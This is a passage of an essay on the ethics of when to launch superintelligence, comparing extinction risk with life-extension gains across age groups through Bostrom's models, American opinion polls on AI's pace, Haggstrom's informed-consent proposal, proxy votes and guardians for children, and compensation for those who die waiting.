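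The young could also reply that launching exposes them to a new danger, whereas waiting leaves the old to die of ageing, which nobody imposed on them. Hansson's right not to have others expose us to risk seems to apply much more directly to the launch than to the delay. In the choice between launching now and in ten years, the old person's complaint is 543 years and the young person's is 180, so waiting is the better choice only if causing a loss counts at least about three times as much as failing to prevent one. Many people would accept a ratio like that between killing and failing to rescue. The old would still have a serious complaint, particularly if someone had the treatment within reach and withheld it.

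### Everyone at 97%, or 97% of everyone?

In Bostrom's simplest model, where the break-even risk is 97%, a 97% chance of killing everyone counts the same as the certain killing of 97% of people, as long as the survivors get 1,400 years of life. Bostrom says in a footnote that his extinction risk could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people a launch would kill. One reader objected that the gamble must be horrible because the certain killing plainly is.

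The reader thought the gamble was worse for anyone who cares even a little about future generations. Three per cent of the world's population is about 250 million people, who could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Choosing the survivors by lottery would give every person the same 3% chance of surviving as the gamble does, so equal chances can't explain why one would be acceptable and the other monstrous.

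This also applies to the more complicated models. In Bostrom's timing model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 32%, which corresponds to killing about 2.7 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Using the world's actual death rate lowers the risk at the best launch time to about 12%, which still corresponds to about a billion deaths.

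Bostrom stressed that a higher life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, and he also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. One is that killing a random part of humanity may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are identical. This is a fair point about a government that declines to ban AI. But it is a much weaker defence of people who launch a system they believe has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because launching it is far more active than allowing progress.

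His other reason is that a lottery equalises people's chances but leads to very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to. He is right about the inequality. By Sarin's measure of outcomes, extinction is perfectly equal, unlike the lottery. But the extra equality comes entirely from killing the remaining 3% whenever the gamble fails, which doesn't seem to benefit the other 97%.

Keeney proved that a preference for balanced individual risks implies a willingness to gamble over the number of deaths. An aversion to catastrophes implies the opposite, so the two concerns conflict. Someone who prefers balanced risks would rather expose each of N people to a separate 1 in N risk of death than have exactly one of them die for certain. With a large N, the separate risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. In the extreme case, the same person would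 prefer a 97% chance of extinction to the certain death of 97% of people.

*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) tested these attitudes and found that most participants were averse to catastrophe. That supports the reader's side of the argument, though choices about a single expected death differ greatly from choices about billions.

The reader's comparison also changes the question about age. Under a policy that killed 97% of people, someone would have to choose the survivors, and one could argue for saving the young or for a lottery that ignored age. If the launch either kills everyone or spares everyone, nobody has to choose who survives.

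## What do people of different ages want, and who speaks for children?

If people judged only by their own expected years of life, the old would want superintelligence sooner than the young. If the extinction risk were 20% and fell by a tenth each year, and medicine gave survivors 1,400 years of life, an 80-year-old would launch immediately and a 20-year-old would wait 23 years. American polls from 2025 and 2026 give this prediction little support. In most polls that report answers by age, older people are more cautious than younger people.

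### Polls on the pace of AI

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which doesn't give percentages by age.

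A Fox News poll from December 2025 also fits the prediction. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters under 30 were more likely to want a slower pace, while those 65 and over were more likely to want faster development.

But in another poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, over-65s were more likely than under-30s to say the country was adopting AI too fast. One possible reason is that the first question mentioned China, which may worry older voters more.

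Several other polls found more caution among older people. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Americans said AI development was too fast. The share was 79% among people aged 65 and over, the highest of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table shows three more polls. The first, described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), was a survey of 2,123 adults on whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The second is a later poll by YouGov (2026). The third, AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), was a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a think tank that supports AI regulation. Respondents chose whether the government should focus on reviewing advanced models for serious risks before release or on helping American companies develop AI quickly.

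| Poll | Answer | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURN News, May 2025 | Companies should go slowly | 74% of Gen Z, 63% of Millennials | 77% of Gen X, 91% of Baby Boomers |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | The pace is about right | 28% of those under 45 | 18% of those 45 and over |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Focus on safety review | 55% of those aged 18 to 34 | 78% of those 65 and over |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Focus on speed | 28% of those aged 18 to 34 | 9% of those 65 and over |

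The 23-point gap on safety review is too large to be due to chance. AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies roughly nine points for the 215 youngest respondents and eight for the 306 oldest. The age groups also differ in other ways. For example, 90% of the oldest respondents were white, compared with 49% of the youngest. But support for safety review was only eight points higher among white respondents than among Black respondents, so race can explain only a small part of the gap.

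### What the polls can't show

These questions are about the AI that people see around them. A young person who says it is moving too fast may be thinking of work. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, Gen Z were the most pessimistic generation about jobs. Young adults have also become more negative about AI in general. In Gallup (2026), 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said it does more harm than good, up from 27% two years earlier. We can't tell from any of these answers how young people would weigh a risk of extinction against a longer life.

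Polls that do mention extinction find widespread worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. These results combine adults of all ages, so they don't test the prediction about age.

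Such worries can also change for reasons unrelated to how long people expect to live. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. People may also say that extinction is likely without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

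If the risk is 20%, the model implies that only people over about 75 would launch at once, while a 60-year-old would wait six years. A poll that groups everyone over 65 together therefore mixes people who should want a delay with people who shouldn't. Even an 80-year-old who wants an early launch has good reason to support a safety review that takes a few weeks.

A better survey would have people choose between specific options, such as a launch today with a 20% risk that everyone dies and a launch in ten years with a 7% risk. It would state the chance that success brings effective treatment for ageing, and vary that chance across questions or respondents. It would also need enough people over 80 to report their answers separately. None of the polls above measured what extinction risk people would accept for a longer life, so Haggstrom's guess that most people would refuse even 1% remains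 untested.

### Why preferences can differ from self-interest

Bostrom doesn't expect opinion polls to match his calculations. In a footnote, he points out that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. People may also care about their relatives or future generations, and a few may want to build superintelligence for glory or profit. Others may misunderstand their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable.

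The last possibility could mean that some support for speed goes unreported. In an online discussion in 2023, one writer wanted AI to arrive as late as possible while still saving them and the people close to them. The writer had met suspicion or hostility when saying so in person, and wondered whether many people secretly agreed. Someone replied that most decent people would give up their own lives to prevent the extinction of their civilisation. An 80-year-old who wants faster AI but expects that reaction might well tell an interviewer that AI should slow down. But this can't explain why older people are more cautious than younger ones unless older people are more reluctant to admit to wanting speed.

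Love for relatives is a more obvious explanation. An old woman may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so these feelings "might total up to roughly a wash".

He is right about the total if everyone has about the same number of close relatives. Suppose each person has four, and values a year of a relative's life at half a year of their own. Each person's years then count three times in the sum of everyone's preferences, once for the person and half for each of the four relatives. This triples the weight of old and young people's interests alike, so the best launch date stays the same.

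But family ties can still change how individuals would vote. Suppose the choice is between launching now at a 20% risk and launching in five years at 12%, again with 1,400 years of life after success. By waiting, a 20-year-old gains 115 expected years and a 50-year-old about 90, while an 80-year-old loses 199. The last column of the table shows how much a voter would have to care about each relative, compared with themselves, to switch sides.

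| Voter | Own change from waiting | Relatives' total change | Care needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, no close relatives | −199 | 0 | Never switches |
| Aged 80, two children of 50 and four grandchildren of 20 | −199 | +640 | 31% |
| Aged 20, two parents of 50 and one grandparent of 80 | +115 | −19 | Never switches |
| Aged 20, two parents of 50 and two grandparents of 80 | +115 | −218 | 53% |

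The grandmother with six descendants would choose the delay if she cared about each of them a third as much as about herself. For a ten-year delay, in which she would lose 543 years, she would have to care about each descendant 56% as much as about herself. Caring about family is less likely to change her grandchildren's choice, because their parents also benefit from waiting. In a vote, family ties would therefore probably favour a moderate delay, even if their effects cancelled out when everyone's interests were added together.

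These numbers assume that grandparents and grandchildren care about each other equally. If parents and grandparents care more, the case for delay is stronger. Friendship is harder to assess. Bostrom notes that the very old may have outlived many of their friends, while the very young haven't met many people yet.

### What old patients say about their own lives

Relatives and doctors can misjudge how much an old person values the time they have left. In a 1998 hospital study by Tsevat and colleagues, which Bostrom cites, most patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. They therefore valued a year in their present condition at least 11/12 (about 92%) as much as a healthy one. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time.

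The study shows that many very old and sick people want to go on living. It doesn't show that they would accept the risk of a launch, because giving up a month for certain is different from taking a 20% chance of dying today. Their answers also weaken the argument for launching early to improve their health. If these patients value a year in hospital condition at 92% of a healthy one, better health alone would add little for them, and their main reason to want an early launch would be the extra years.

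### Haggstrom on consent

In the model, a 58-year-old like Haggstrom would wait six or seven years if the initial risk were 20%. His opposition to haste is therefore compatible with self-interest, but he gives other reasons. He objects that the paper measures people's well-being rather than what they want. For instance, he cares about future generations, and Bostrom's discussion of caring about others covers only people alive today.

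Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to defend the calculations by arguing that people are confused about their own preferences and would, on reflection, want what the model recommends. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies in exchange for the possibility of very long lives.

His alternative is informed consent, which he defends in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree, rather than everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

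About 24% of the world's people are under 15. If they can't consent, about two-thirds of everyone aged 15 or over would have to agree to make up more than half of humanity. The American polls suggest that support for a launch at any substantial risk would fall far short of that.

A majority vote is also weaker than the consent doctors need. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because the other patients on the ward voted for it. Haggstrom's proposal is closer to a democratic decision, which binds people who disagree. That seems unavoidable for a risk nobody can opt out of, but the people who voted no would still face a danger they had refused.

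Ensuring that voters are "informed" is harder. Patients considering heart surgery can ask how often the operation has killed people like them, but there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has launched one before. Voters would need at least a range of honest estimates of the extinction risk, how fast it was falling, and the chance that treatment for ageing would reach them. These estimates shouldn't come only from developers who want to launch. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

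Haggstrom's rule requires consent for a launch but not for a delay. Similarly, a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain from operating. But a patient who wants an operation can usually look for another surgeon, whereas in a world vote, younger people who don't urgently need a launch could outvote an 80-year-old who does.

### Who speaks for children?

Children under 15 have 37% of all remaining years of life, but they can't vote on the risk or give informed consent to it. Parents normally consent to medical treatment for them, but only when the treatment is in the child's interest. An AI launch might not meet that test. Suppose success gives people 1,400 years of life, and each year counts for 3% less than the one before. The break-even risk of extinction, above which a launch is against a person's interest, is then about 9% for an American five-year-old and 15% for a 20-year-old.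 Without discounting, the five-year-old's break-even risk is about 95%, so a conscientious parent would first have to decide how much the child's distant future matters.

A child would also choose a later date than its parents. With no discounting and the same risk, which starts at 20% and falls, the best wait is 15 years for a parent of 40 and about 29 years for a five-year-old.

**Proxy votes** would give parents an extra vote for each child. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed this in 1986 to make governments pay more attention to families. Members of the German parliament put forward similar plans in 2003 and 2008, but parliament didn't adopt them, so there is little evidence of how parents would use such votes.

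The models give some idea of how much proxy votes for children could matter. Suppose every adult in the world voted for the launch date that was best for them, assuming American death rates. The date that suited the voter of median age would win, because half of the voters would want to wait longer and half less. The median adult is about 42 and would wait about 14 years. If parents also voted for their children and chose the best date for each child, the median age would fall to about 31 and the wait would rise to about 18 years. If parents used the extra votes for their own preferred date instead, the result would hardly change, since most parents are already near the middle of the adult age range.

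**A lower voting age** lets young people speak for themselves. Austria lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007, and Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum. In an Electoral Commission survey afterwards, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54% of 18- to 24-year-olds. This is good evidence that many teenagers will take part in an important decision, though people tend to overreport voting.

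Letting 16- and 17-year-olds vote would have little effect on the choice of a launch date, because it would lower the median voter's age worldwide by only about a year. Young voters also might not ask for a delay. In the AIPI poll, 35% of people aged 18 to 34 opposed a formal safety review for advanced models, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. Five-year-olds would still be excluded at any plausible voting age.

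Guardians could represent children of every age. Courts can already appoint someone to protect a child's interests when they conflict with the parents'. Some countries have created public offices with a similar purpose. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, though ministers also cited its cost. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 but let it lapse about five years later, so an office like this may need legal protection to survive disagreements with the government.

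These offices speak for people who don't exist yet as well as for living children. On the person-affecting view, a guardian in a launch decision should represent only living children, whose interests differ. A child with a fatal illness may need an early launch as much as any 80-year-old does. The guardian would also have to consider that children could lose their grandparents, and perhaps their parents, during a long delay.

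In the hospital study, even people who spoke for a single patient misjudged what that patient wanted, and a small child, unlike those patients, can't correct a guardian's mistakes. A guardian would therefore do better to publish how each launch date would affect children, and the assumptions behind those figures, than to claim to know how children would vote. The guardian would have some influence with the power to demand risk estimates from developers and postpone a launch for a fixed period, but a permanent veto would let one official decide whether today's old people ever get treatment.

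### Can anyone compensate the people left behind?

The writer who wanted AI at the last safe moment also noticed that this moment depends on a person's life expectancy. The writer argued that a political system powerful enough to choose the date would be negotiating over who gets left behind and who gets to live indefinitely. The writer saw little room for a deal, because fairly compensating those left behind seems impossible.

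This framing overstates how neatly a launch date divides people by age. After ten years, 44% of today's American 80-year-olds would still be alive and about 1% of today's 20-year-olds would be dead. The writer thinks this uncertainty would limit outrage over the decision. The framing also assumes that success would bring treatment quickly enough to save people who are close to death.

Whether an 80-year-old could be compensated for waiting depends on how many years of life a successful launch is assumed to bring. If it gives 1,400 years, the 80-year-old loses 543 expected years by waiting ten years, and no pension or medical care could make up for that. If it adds only 20 years, the loss is about six years. Better medicine could make up for that by raising the 80-year-old's remaining life expectancy to that of an average 70-year-old, which is six or seven years longer. If it adds no years,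 the 80-year-old can expect to live slightly longer by waiting and needs no compensation.

Some people who replied to the writer suggested cryonics, which the writer gave a few per cent chance of success. If the chance were 5% and anyone revived after a successful launch lived 1,400 years, free cryonics would give about 36 expected years to an 80-year-old facing a ten-year delay. It would have to work about three times in four to make up for the whole loss from the delay. Cryonics is also unavailable in many places. One of those who replied, who had a 95-year-old grandfather in India, said that facilities there could preserve only organs and eggs.

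So on the most optimistic view of what AI can do, the writer is right that full compensation is impossible. That doesn't settle when to launch, because a failed launch would leave children with no compensation at all, while people who wait can receive some during their lives. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, since some patients die while a useful drug is still in trials. Many countries let seriously ill patients try unapproved drugs when no other treatment is left. A government that supported a delay could likewise allow experimental treatments for ageing, pay for them, and offer them first to the people least likely to live until the launch.
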